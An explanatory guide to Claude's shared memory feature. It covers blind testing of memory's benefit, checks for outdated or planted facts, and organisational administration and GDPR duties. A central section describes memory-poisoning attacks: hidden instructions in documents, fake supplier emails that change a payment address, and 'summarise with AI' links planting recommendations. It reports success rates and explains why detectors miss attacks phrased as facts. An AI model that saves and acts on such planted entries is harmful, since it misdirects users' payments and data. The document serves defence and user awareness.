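Filtering memories more strictly is less promising. *PersistBench* tested including only memories that were close enough in meaning to the question. The strictest setting reduced the use of irrelevant facts from 50% to zero and deference to the user's beliefs from 88% to 14%, but the failure rate on cases where the model needed its memories rose from 20% to 97%. Instructions that distinguished relevant from irrelevant memories, and told the model not to treat the user's opinions as facts, gave a better balance.

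The way a user asks may also matter. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, models without a profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it. Adding "tell me if you think I'm wrong" to a question is easy and might help whether memory is on or off.

### A test with 20 tasks

Published tests can't show whether memory improves a particular user's work. She can get a rough answer by doing 20 ordinary tasks twice, once with memory on and once with it paused, and comparing the results without knowing which is which. It's best to start after Claude has had a few weeks to build up its memory.

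1. Turn off "Search and reference chats" for the whole test, so that memory is the only difference between the two versions.
2. Use the next 20 tasks that come up at work, including those where memory seems irrelevant. Old tasks are unsuitable because Claude may have saved details from them. Write down each request before running it.
3. Toss a coin to decide which version to run first. Paste the same request into a new conversation each time, with the same model, instructions and connected services. Keep Claude's first finished result, without asking for changes.
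4. For Cowork tasks, use cloud sessions and give each version its own copy of the files, so that the second can't read what the first produced.
5. Ask a colleague to save the two results as A and B in random order and keep the key. Someone working alone can rename the files at random and wait a week before reading them.
6. For each pair, choose the result that needs less work before it can be used, or call it a tie. Look at the key only after judging all 20.

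For this test, turning off "Memory" in the "+" menu works as well as pausing it for the account, and you don't have to open the settings for every task.

Suppose the museum officer records no ties and prefers the version with memory 15 times out of 20. If memory made no difference, each choice would be like a coin toss. Of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of 20 tosses, 21,700 have at least 15 heads, a probability of about 0.021. She would have been just as surprised by 15 choices against memory, so she uses a two-sided sign test, which doubles the probability to about 0.04.

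By the usual threshold of 0.05, 15 out of 20 is enough to suggest a real difference. With 14, the probability is about 0.12, which is too high. She leaves out ties, so with four ties she would need 13 of the remaining 16. She should also settle on 20 tasks in advance, because stopping as soon as memory is ahead makes a lucky result more likely.

A score of 15 leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain, since memory could be better in anywhere from about 51% to 91% of such tasks. A lower score wouldn't show that memory is useless, because even if she truly preferred the version with memory 70% of the time, she would have only about a 42% chance of reaching 15.

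Her judgments may not be completely blind, since she can tell that a letter was written with memory if it uses her preferred greeting. Before looking at the key, she can write down which version she thinks used memory. If she's nearly always right, her opinion of the feature may have influenced her choices.

The test also slightly understates how well she would do without memory, because in practice she would add the missing background to her request. To measure the time memory saves, she could do a few more tasks with memory paused and a five-line brief, and time how long she spends writing the brief and editing the output. If the brief works as well as memory and takes a minute to write, she could put it in a project's instructions and do without general memory for that work.

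### Checks for outdated facts, stray details and changed opinions

Serious errors can be too rare to show up in 20 tasks. If memory causes a bad mistake in one task out of 100, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 will contain one. It makes sense to look for likely problems directly, with separate checks that don't count towards the score:

| Check | What the officer does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
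| Changed fact | Tells Claude the group limit is now 30, then asks in a new chat for a reply to a class of 28 | Claude accepts the booking |
| False assumption | Asks in another chat, "As our limit is 25, how should I split a class of 28?" | Claude points out the new limit |
| Knock-on change | Says visits have moved to the ground floor, then asks for access information | Claude drops or questions the old warning about steps |
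| Irrelevant detail | Asks how to remove a red wine stain | Claude doesn't mention the museum |
| Invented memory | Asks, "What did I tell you about our Tuesday discount?" when there is none | Claude has no record of it |
| Stored opinion | Asks whether Saturday workshops are worth keeping, with memory on and off | The conclusion is the same |
| Changed opinion | Tells Claude she no longer thinks the workshops lose money, then asks again | Claude doesn't rely on her old view |

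The idea for the invented memory comes from *OP-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a model goes along with things the user never told it. When she asks about the workshops, she should attach the same attendance and income figures each time and not hint at the answer she wants. A model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so she should ask each version three times. If Claude recommends closing the workshops in all three answers with memory on and in none with memory off, her stored opinion is a likely cause.

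Passing a few checks is weak evidence of safety. Even if Claude handles five changed facts correctly, it could still fail on as many as 45% of similar ones. A failure is more informative, because she can check under Topics whether Claude's memory still had the old limit or had the new one and Claude didn't use it.

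## Keeping false or hostile entries out of memory

A memory entry can be wrong because Claude misunderstood the user or because someone else deliberately misled Claude. Claude saves facts while it works, including when it reads emails, files and web pages written by strangers. If a stranger's text leads Claude to save something, Claude treats this planted entry as information from the user in later conversations.

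### How outside text gets into memory

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a page, file or email so that a model may follow them as if the user had given them. It works because the model receives everything in its context window, including the user's request and the body of an email, as one sequence of text. The model has no reliable way to tell instructions it should follow from text it should only read.

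*Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) describes an attack that researchers demonstrated within 48 hours of Cowork's launch. They used invisible white text in a Word document to instruct Cowork to find financial documents and upload them to an attacker's account.

An attack like this normally ends with the task, but memory can make it last. Suppose a bookkeeper at a furniture workshop asks Cowork to sort a month of supplier emails. One email, apparently from Marlow Timber, gives a new email address for the company's accounts department. Claude saves this in a topic called "Suppliers", as it would any useful detail about her work. Five weeks later, she asks in chat for an email to Marlow about a disputed invoice, and Claude addresses the draft to the attacker who sent the fake email.

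The attacker only needed Claude to read one email and did not need access to her account. The email contained a false claim that Claude had no obvious reason to doubt, and it did not include a command.

Anthropic's ban on storing financial account numbers offers some protection, because Claude shouldn't save a supplier's "new" bank account number. But Claude could still record that the payment details on Marlow's latest invoice are the correct ones, because that entry would contain no account number.

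### What sharing memory changes

Planted entries can now spread in more ways than they could before 25 August 2026:

| Where Claude reads the hostile text | Where an entry could take effect before | Where it could take effect now |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Later chats | Later chats and cloud sessions |
| Cowork task outside a project | Nowhere | Later chats and cloud sessions |
| Cowork task in a project | The same project | The same project and, unless "Use account memory" is off, conversations outside projects |

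The experiments described below used other memory systems, so these routes are an inference from how Claude's memory works, not a test result.

Cowork probably adds more to the first column than the table suggests. In chat, users mostly paste in or attach text they have at least glanced at. A Cowork task might open 50 emails and a dozen websites, and the user may never look at most of them. The last column also matters more in Cowork, because Cowork can act on a planted entry. If the entry recommends a certain supplier, a task might put that supplier into an order.

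Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* explains Cowork's risks in terms of what Claude can see and what it is allowed to do. Both depend on the current task unless Claude has memory, in which case an email it read in October can affect a payment it helps prepare in December.

Sharing may be less dangerous than the table implies. A planted entry about timber suppliers is unlikely to matter when the bookkeeper asks for a birthday speech. Claude may also retrieve the planted entry less often when the memory holds many genuine ones. Experiments on other systems support both points.

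### Attempts to influence real assistants

The best-documented attempts to plant entries in an assistant's memory came from ordinary companies that wanted publicity. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to make an assistant remember a recommendation. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products.

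The links were often behind a button offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request was for a summary, but it also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests also included whole paragraphs of advertising to be saved to memory. Free tools for adding these buttons to a website made the method easy to copy.

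Microsoft includes Claude among the assistants that such links can open, but doesn't report whether any attempt succeeded with Claude. It says the effect varied between assistants and changed over time, but gives no success rates. Microsoft also says it has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

These links are hard to defend against because the text arrives in the user's own message, so a safeguard against untrusted emails and web pages might not apply to it. But if the app shows the request before sending it, the user has a good chance of spotting the problem, because Claude doesn't need to remember anything to write a summary.

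*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) mentions in passing that security researchers also reported memory attacks on Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock in 2025.

### How often planted entries worked in experiments

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack very similar to the one on the bookkeeper in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. They gave five AI agents a memory of a simulated working week and then sent each one a hostile email or calendar invitation. In one scenario, the message said a colleague's address had changed. Later, the user made an ordinary request, such as asking the agent to email that colleague.

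Across 16 scenarios and four models, the agents stored the planted information about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time. The lowest rate for any combination of agent and model was 28%, for an agent that stored past tasks as examples to learn from and so was less likely to treat a memory as established fact.

Dash and colleagues found larger differences between agents. They ran 3,240 test cases on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the model GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw saved the hostile content in 34% of cases on average, and HERMES in 67%. Saved content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

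Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. HERMES saves more freely and automatically loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw has to search its memory before reading an entry. If Claude opens topics only when they seem relevant, as some evidence suggests, it may be harder to attack than a system that loads everything. But Claude also saves facts without being asked, which helps an attacker.

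The most detailed comparison of memory systems is by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*. They added hostile text to a single tool result, such as the contents of an email, and then had an agent carry on with ordinary tasks. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and used one of five open-source memory systems. The table gives the share of runs in which the text influenced at least one later task:

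| Memory system | Simple text | Text refined for that system | Memory with about 50 earlier conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

Another model refined the text by repeatedly rewriting it and testing each version on practice tasks. The first two columns come from runs with one kind of work, such as banking, but the last column comes from runs that mixed four kinds, so the earlier conversations explain only part of the drop. Still, among the mixed runs, every system retrieved the text less often when its memory already held earlier conversations than when it started empty.

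The planted text affected a much smaller share of individual tasks than of runs. With about 50 earlier conversations in memory, it influenced at most 5.3% of later tasks in any system. A user could therefore have a planted entry in memory for weeks and see nothing odd in most answers.

In all five systems, the planted content also spread to other entries. An agent that acted on it sometimes saved a record of what it had done, and the record contained the same instruction. Deleting the original entry would then leave a copy behind.

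The researchers in the three studies used systems for developers and designed their attacks to succeed, so the percentages don't show how often Claude would save or follow a planted entry. But every system they tested was vulnerable in at least some conditions, so memory is unlikely to be safe by default.

Some older, higher attack success rates are less relevant here. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack called MINJA planted entries more than 95% of the time and succeeded 70% of the time, but under idealised conditions. MINJA also requires the attacker to send queries to the agent directly, which a stranger can't do with someone's personal Claude account.

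### Defences and their measured effect

Prompt-injection detectors mostly look for commands, so they often miss false facts. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors. The best, PromptArmor, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those that looked like legitimate content. Retraining or adapting the detectors for memory attacks helped little overall.

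Torres and colleagues found an even larger gap. In their test, PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini detected 85% of messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests. The fake email from Marlow Timber is of the second kind.

It makes more sense to check an entry when the system is about to save it. Torres and colleagues built three such filters. The strictest uses a model to score each proposed entry from 0 to 1 on seven questions, with higher scores for safer or more useful content. If the entry could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and so scores below 0.6 on the first question, the filter rejects it immediately. Otherwise it calculates a total:

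F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

C is the average of the scores for sensitivity and trust in the source. N is the average of the other four scores, which cover whether the text contradicts existing memories, contains orders, can be verified, and will be useful. The filter rejects anything with a total below 0.4. A second model then checks for signs that hostile text has manipulated the first one.

Suppose a client writes that she wants her table delivered on a Tuesday. This entry could score 1.0 for sensitivity and 0.3 for source, so C is 0.65. If N is 0.85, the total is 0.73 and the entry passes. The new address for Marlow Timber would probably fail the first question because it redirects messages. A genuine change of address would fail too, since the filter can't distinguish true changes from false ones.

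This filter reduced the share of planted entries that agents stored to an average of 15% on three of the four models, but it didn't work well on Llama 3.1 8B. A simpler version let through 70–84% of planted entries on Gemini 2.5 Flash, perhaps partly because it rated contact details as almost harmless, even though some of the attacks relied on a changed address. Checking entries again when the agent retrieved them made all three filters considerably more effective, and Torres and colleagues report little loss of usefulness.

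*MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when a system saves an entry become much weaker against anything more complex than a single false statement. An attacker can, for example, split harmful content between several entries or write an entry that matters only in a certain situation. Sunil and colleagues had trouble setting their filter's threshold, because a strict filter could block every entry and a lenient one could miss subtle attacks.

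### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic mentions safeguards and evaluations on its help page for memory but doesn't explain whether they cover planted entries. Dartmouth's guide lists protections for Cowork in general: Claude is trained to recognise suspicious instructions, content is scanned for injection attempts, and Claude asks permission before permanently deleting files.

According to Borah, who works for the AI security company Akto, Anthropic reports that about 1% of injections still succeed despite its defences. Borah argues that with thousands of sessions a day, a successful attack is certain. That overstates the risk to any one user, because the 1% applies to attacks and most sessions contain none. But an attacker who tries repeatedly has a much better chance than 1%.

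Anthropic's system cards, the capability and safety reports it publishes with new models, give more detailed figures. VentureBeat summarised the results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When Claude operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

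Those figures are out of date as a measure of Claude's resistance. Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection, and the November system card for Fable and Mythos 5.2 has a section on the subject (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The Opus 4.6 results cover attacks on a coding environment and a graphical interface, not on saved memory.

A low injection rate within a task is still useful, because Claude is less likely to obey a hidden command to save something. But it provides little evidence about false facts, which Claude can save without obeying a command. To measure that risk, Anthropic would have to show Claude hostile content in one session and test its behaviour in another, as Dash and colleagues did. Readers comparing system cards can check for that kind of test before treating a result as evidence about memory.

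### Precautions, in order

Users can do the most to prevent planted entries before a task starts. After that, they can try to find the entries early and stop them from causing harm.

1. **Limit what the task can read.** The bookkeeper can connect the folder with this month's invoices and leave out the rest of her documents. Dartmouth recommends allowing only trusted websites, especially where the user is logged in or where money is involved. If most of the material comes from strangers, as with job applications, she should turn memory off before her first message. Hostile text could still affect that task, so she should also use manual approval for anything that is hard to undo.
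2. **Review new topics afterwards.** She should do this on the same day, while she still remembers what she told Claude. If the task was in a project, she needs to check the project's memory as well.
3. **Treat remembered payment details and recipients as unconfirmed.** Before sending money or confidential files, she should call the supplier on a number from an old contract. A number in the suspicious email is no use, because the attacker may answer it.
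4. **Remove suspect entries and their source.** She should first copy the wording, in case she needs to report it, and move the hostile email or file somewhere Claude can't read it. Then she can delete the related chats and the topic, and look for copies in other topics.

She wants Claude to remember who delivers what, so turning memory off every time she works with her regular suppliers would be a nuisance. A project with "Use account memory" off is a good compromise. A planted entry could still cause trouble with her supplier emails, but it shouldn't reach her other work.

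She can also use the project's instructions to ask Claude to show her the recipient and the source of the address before it sends anything. This takes little effort, but hostile text might lead Claude to ignore the instruction, and Claude can be wrong about where a fact came from, so she still has to read the address herself.

The simplest defense against links that offer an AI summary is not to click them. A user can instead open a new chat, paste in the article's address and write the request herself, so that none of it comes from the company behind the link. The page itself could still contain hidden instructions.

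Removing a planted entry may not end the attack. Borah warns that a successful injection could create a scheduled task that runs every night, so the user should also check her scheduled tasks, and her sent emails for anything that went to the false address. Microsoft suggests considering a full memory reset after clicking a questionable link, but with Claude that's rarely worth doing for one bad entry.

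### What the list of topics helps a user catch

The bookkeeper can find some planted entries under Topics without technical knowledge. Others look just like the entries she would expect:

| Entry | Would she notice it? |
|---|---|
| "Prefers Oakline for accounting software" | Yes, if she has never expressed that preference |
| "Supplier payments don't need a second check" | Very probably, since it contradicts the workshop's rules |
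| Marlow's address with one letter changed | Only if she compares it with an old invoice |
| "Sam checks changes to supplier details" and, in another topic, "Sam is away until January" | Probably not, because each seems harmless alone |

She can judge an entry more easily by asking who could have told Claude this, as well as whether it seems true. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe a label showing where an entry came from. If she doesn't recognise an address, she can ask Claude to search her old chats for it and compare the results with the original email. If she can't trace an entry to something she said or a source she trusts, it's worth deleting even if it looks plausible, because she can easily add it back if it turns out to be true.

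Reviewing the list also doesn't protect her from hostile text outside memory, such as the fake email in her inbox. If she reviews memory only once a month, Claude could use a planted address for several weeks before she sees it. So for supplier details, she should check the recipient each time as well as reviewing the list.

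## Running shared memory in an organisation

Each member of a Team or Enterprise account has a separate memory. The employer decides whether members can use memory. It can also obtain copies of what the memory contains, and is probably responsible for it under data protection law. The owner, who administers the account, makes most of these decisions.

Shared projects may be an exception, because colleagues can work in the same project and Anthropic doesn't say whether they also share its memory. An owner can test this by having one member save a harmless fact in the project and another ask Claude for it.

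### Which organisations can use it

As of 22 November 2026, Anthropic doesn't offer the new memory to organisations with public-sector agreements or agreements under HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Enterprise customers have been able to switch on the HIPAA configuration themselves since July, and an owner who does this should expect to lose shared memory. In August, Anthropic also excluded organisations that set their own retention period for chats, but they can now use memory if they have the merged version of chat and Cowork.

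Memory in Cowork also requires cloud sessions. In organisations without the merged version, these are on by default on Team plans and off by default on Enterprise plans. An Enterprise owner has to turn on "Run Cowork in the cloud" and then grant it to a group of members. If the owner enables only memory, it will work in chat but not in Cowork.

### Current defaults and the switch for the organisation

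Owners find the memory switch under Organization settings > Capabilities. Its default and its effect have both changed since August:

| | 31 August 2026 | 22 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory switch for the organisation | Off | On |
| Memory for each member | Members choose once an owner enables it | On from the start in most organisations created since 31 October, off in older ones |
| Sensitive topics for the organisation | Off | Default not stated |
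| Effect of turning memory off | Deletes every member's entries at once | Keeps the entries but stops Claude using them |

The August documentation was confusing because it also covered the daily summary, which was on by default for Enterprise organisations. Anthropic has since removed the sentence on defaults from its release notes. With the new cut-off date, that sentence would no longer be correct for every organisation.

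The cut-off is based on when the organisation was first created, even if it has since upgraded its plan. Memory isn't on by default in HIPAA-enabled organisations, on Anthropic's government platforms or in Claude for Teachers. It also stays off for anyone who turned it off with the same account.

In a new organisation, Claude may start saving facts before anyone has told the members about memory. The owner should turn memory off for the organisation on the first day, explain the feature, and then turn it back on. In an older organisation, members have to turn memory on themselves, and the owner can't do it for them.

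Memory is worth trying in teams that produce the same kinds of documents for the same readers. It's a poor fit for a law firm that must keep two clients' information separate, unless its lawyers reliably use projects with "Use account memory" turned off.

### Whether to allow sensitive topics

Sensitive topics, such as health and religion, have a separate control. Even if the owner allows them, Claude saves nothing about them until a member opts in. On Enterprise plans, an owner can grant memory to particular groups, but Anthropic lists no separate permission for sensitive topics, so the owner probably can't allow them for only one team.

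Most employers should leave memories about sensitive subjects, such as health, turned off. An employee with dyslexia can ask Claude to remember "short paragraphs, large headings" without giving the reason, so the employer doesn't hold a health record it doesn't need. The case for allowing these memories is stronger where the work concerns such subjects, as at a mental health charity.

European employers have a legal reason for caution too. Under the GDPR, a business interest isn't enough to justify storing health data. Explicit consent can justify it, but employees may not feel free to refuse their employer. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, called relying on employees' consent problematic.

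### Who can read a member's memory

Owners can't open or edit a member's topics in the product. But the organisation's data exports include memory entries and incognito chats, and turning memory off doesn't remove the entries from exports. Anthropic tells members that the Primary Owner, the most senior administrator, can request their data this way. On Enterprise plans, members with a custom role that can manage privacy settings can also run exports.

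An export is an imprecise way to look at one person's memory. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* names only one export type, "All organization data", so an employer who wants to check one entry may end up with everyone's. Asking the member to open the topic and show it is quicker and much less intrusive.

### What an investigator could reconstruct

Suppose a structural engineering firm in Utrecht with 50 employees and an Enterprise plan sends a client a fee proposal with a 12% discount that it had promised only to another client. An engineer drafted the proposal with Claude in March, and in May the firm wants to know whether the discount came from Claude's memory.

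| Question | Can the firm find out? |
|---|---|
| Was memory on for the organisation? | Yes, from the logged changes to the switch |
| Did the engineer's role allow memory? | Yes, if the firm was already recording role changes |
| Had he turned memory on? | Not from the logs |
| What did he ask, and what did Claude write? | Yes, unless someone deleted the chat |
| What does his memory contain now? | Yes, from an export or by asking him |
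| What did it contain in March? | Only if someone made a copy then |
| Who changed an entry since, and when? | No |

Audit logs are available only on Enterprise plans. They cover the past 180 days and identify chats by number, without titles or content. Anthropic says "standard conversation access logging" applies to memory entries, but doesn't explain what this logging records.

The Compliance API lets an Enterprise customer's software retrieve activity records and conversations. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the API keeps activity records for six years but starts recording only when the customer first enables it. The customer should therefore enable it before members start using memory. Only the Primary Owner can do this, according to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*.

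Even then, there are gaps. Anthropic's *Query compliance activities* lists eight personal settings whose changes the compliance feed records, and memory isn't among them. For agents that developers build on Anthropic's platform, the same feed does record when a memory document is created, changed or deleted. If the engineer deleted the March chat, the firm could still see that it had existed and when he deleted it, but *Retrieve and delete chats, files, and projects* says the content would be gone.

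The chat itself may be the best way to link the discount to memory. In the merged version, the firm can retrieve records of the tools Claude used during cloud work, with their inputs and outputs. If Claude opens topics with a tool, the record might show it reading the entry. Anthropic doesn't say whether it does, but the firm could check with a test chat.

The firm could close the gap about March by exporting everything each month, but it would then hold a growing archive of employees' notes and incognito chats in case it ever needed one. That seems disproportionate for an ordinary business.

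### New security controls for Enterprise

On 5 November 2026, Anthropic announced several security features for Enterprise plans, some of them in beta. Anthropic's *Inference hooks overview* describes the one most relevant to memory. Before Claude answers, the feature sends each prompt, each tool result and the text of each uploaded file to a server run by the customer, which allows or blocks it. The server could block a hostile email before Claude reads it and saves anything from it.

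The check would probably still miss false facts that look ordinary. The customer also has to decide whether Claude should carry on without the check or refuse the request when the customer's server fails. Anthropic doesn't say whether the check covers text from memory. Limiting which emails Claude can read is more realistic for a firm of 50 people without its own security team.

### Retention and deletion

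By default, Anthropic keeps an organisation's data indefinitely. Enterprise owners can set a retention period of at least 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. In the merged version, a period that covers chats also applies to current members' memory, including entries made before the owner set the period. The period still applies while memory is off.

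The retention period runs from an entry's last update, so a fact about a former client could stay for years if Claude keeps updating the same topic. Project memory is exempt and stays until someone deletes the project or the project expires under a separate retention period. A Team owner has no retention setting, so they need to ask members to review their topics.

Shortening the retention period is irreversible. Anthropic schedules everything older than the new limit for permanent deletion as soon as the owner saves the change. Deletion can take several days, but Anthropic warns owners not to rely on that delay to undo a mistake.

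Turning memory off used to be irreversible too. An owner following instructions from August might now use the switch to erase everyone's memory, and erase nothing. Members also can't view or delete their entries while the switch is off, so the order matters when ending a trial:

1. Read the current Help Center page, since Anthropic reversed the effect of this switch in less than three months.
2. Keep a copy of anything the organisation must preserve, for example because of a legal dispute.
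3. Ask members to copy out useful facts and then choose "Reset memory".
4. Have each member confirm that Topics and their projects' memories are empty.
5. Turn memory off for the organisation.

The switch doesn't cover Claude Tag or Claude Science, and some projects keep using their own memory. Owners can review Claude Tag's memory files separately.

### What European data protection law asks of an employer

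An employer that has its staff use Claude for work is very likely the controller under the GDPR, meaning the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Anthropic would then be its processor, and Article 28 requires a contract between them.

Article 5 limits personal data to "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". If the firm in Utrecht introduces memory to help people draft documents, it can't simply export the entries later to judge who works hardest. Article 5 also lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. A retention period helps, but it removes entries that nobody has updated, which may not be the ones the firm no longer needs.

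The firm also needs a legal basis under Article 6. A member turning memory on doesn't settle this, because of the doubts about employees' consent. Employers often rely on legitimate interests instead, which they must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. If the use is likely to create a high risk, Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before the use begins. Article 88 lets countries add their own rules for employment, so the firm should also check Dutch law.

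Shared memory makes access requests hard to answer. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them, and Article 12 normally gives it one month to respond. Members can read their own topics, but a colleague or client who has never used Claude may appear in several members' memories, which the owner can't search in the product. The organisation would have to either ask each member to check their own memory or go through a full export, then remove other people's confidential information before replying.

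### What to tell members before they opt in

Articles 13 and 14 require the employer to tell people how it uses their data, including people whose data it gets from someone else. For memory, a one-page notice to members should cover these points:

- what the firm wants memory to be used for, and what it will not use the entries for
- that the firm can export topics and incognito chats, and who may order an export
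- that deleting a chat leaves its topics in place
- that members shouldn't ask Claude to remember colleagues' illnesses, disputes or pay
- how to turn memory off, for one task or altogether, and that nobody will hold it against them

The firm should also mention memory in its privacy notice for clients. It should give members their notice in time to read it before memory starts, because many people reasonably assume that "incognito" means their employer can't see the chat.

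### A pilot in a firm of 50

The engineering firm opened its account in 2025, so memory is off for each member until they turn it on. The firm has the merged version and wants to try memory with 10 people for eight weeks.

On an Enterprise plan, an owner can use custom roles to limit memory to a pilot group of 10 people. She creates a standard role without memory and a pilot role with it, and assigns each to a group. Then she sets every ordinary member's role to "Custom", including the 40 who aren't in the pilot, because custom roles only restrict members with that setting. The standard role must use "Only selected", since "All capabilities" would include memory. A member with several roles gets the permissions of all of them, so one forgotten role can give someone access to memory. The owner can check for this with "View effective role".

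A Team plan doesn't have custom roles, so once memory is available there, the other 40 people can turn it on too. The firm can only ask them not to.

The owner should include a few sceptics who agree to take part, because volunteers tend to like what they volunteered for. Members spend three weeks building up their memories, then four weeks comparing the 20 tasks with and without memory. In the last week they review their topics, and a colleague outside the pilot makes a practice access request.

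| Measure | Extend | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred memory in most of their tasks | At least 8 of 10 | 5 or fewer |
| Confidential details sent to the wrong person because of memory | None | One serious case |
| Topics that are wrong or out of date at the review | Under 10% | Over 25% |
| Time spent reviewing memory | Less than the time it saves | More than the time it saves |
| Practice access request | Complete answer within a week | No complete answer within a month |

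Counting people rather than tasks keeps two enthusiasts from deciding the result. If memory made no difference, the chance of at least 8 out of 10 people preferring it would be about 5.5%. If it helped 80% of people, the firm would have about a 68% chance of reaching 8. These odds are good enough for a decision the firm can reverse. If 6 or 7 people prefer memory, or another measure gives a middling result, the firm should fix the most obvious problem and run the pilot for another four weeks.

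The second row needs more caution. If each member completes 15 tasks a week with memory on, the pilot covers 1,200 tasks. Even if none of them causes a serious disclosure, the true rate could still be about 0.25%, or nearly two cases a week once all 50 people use memory. So after a good pilot, the firm should add one more team of 10 or 15 and keep checking recipients and client details before sending anything.
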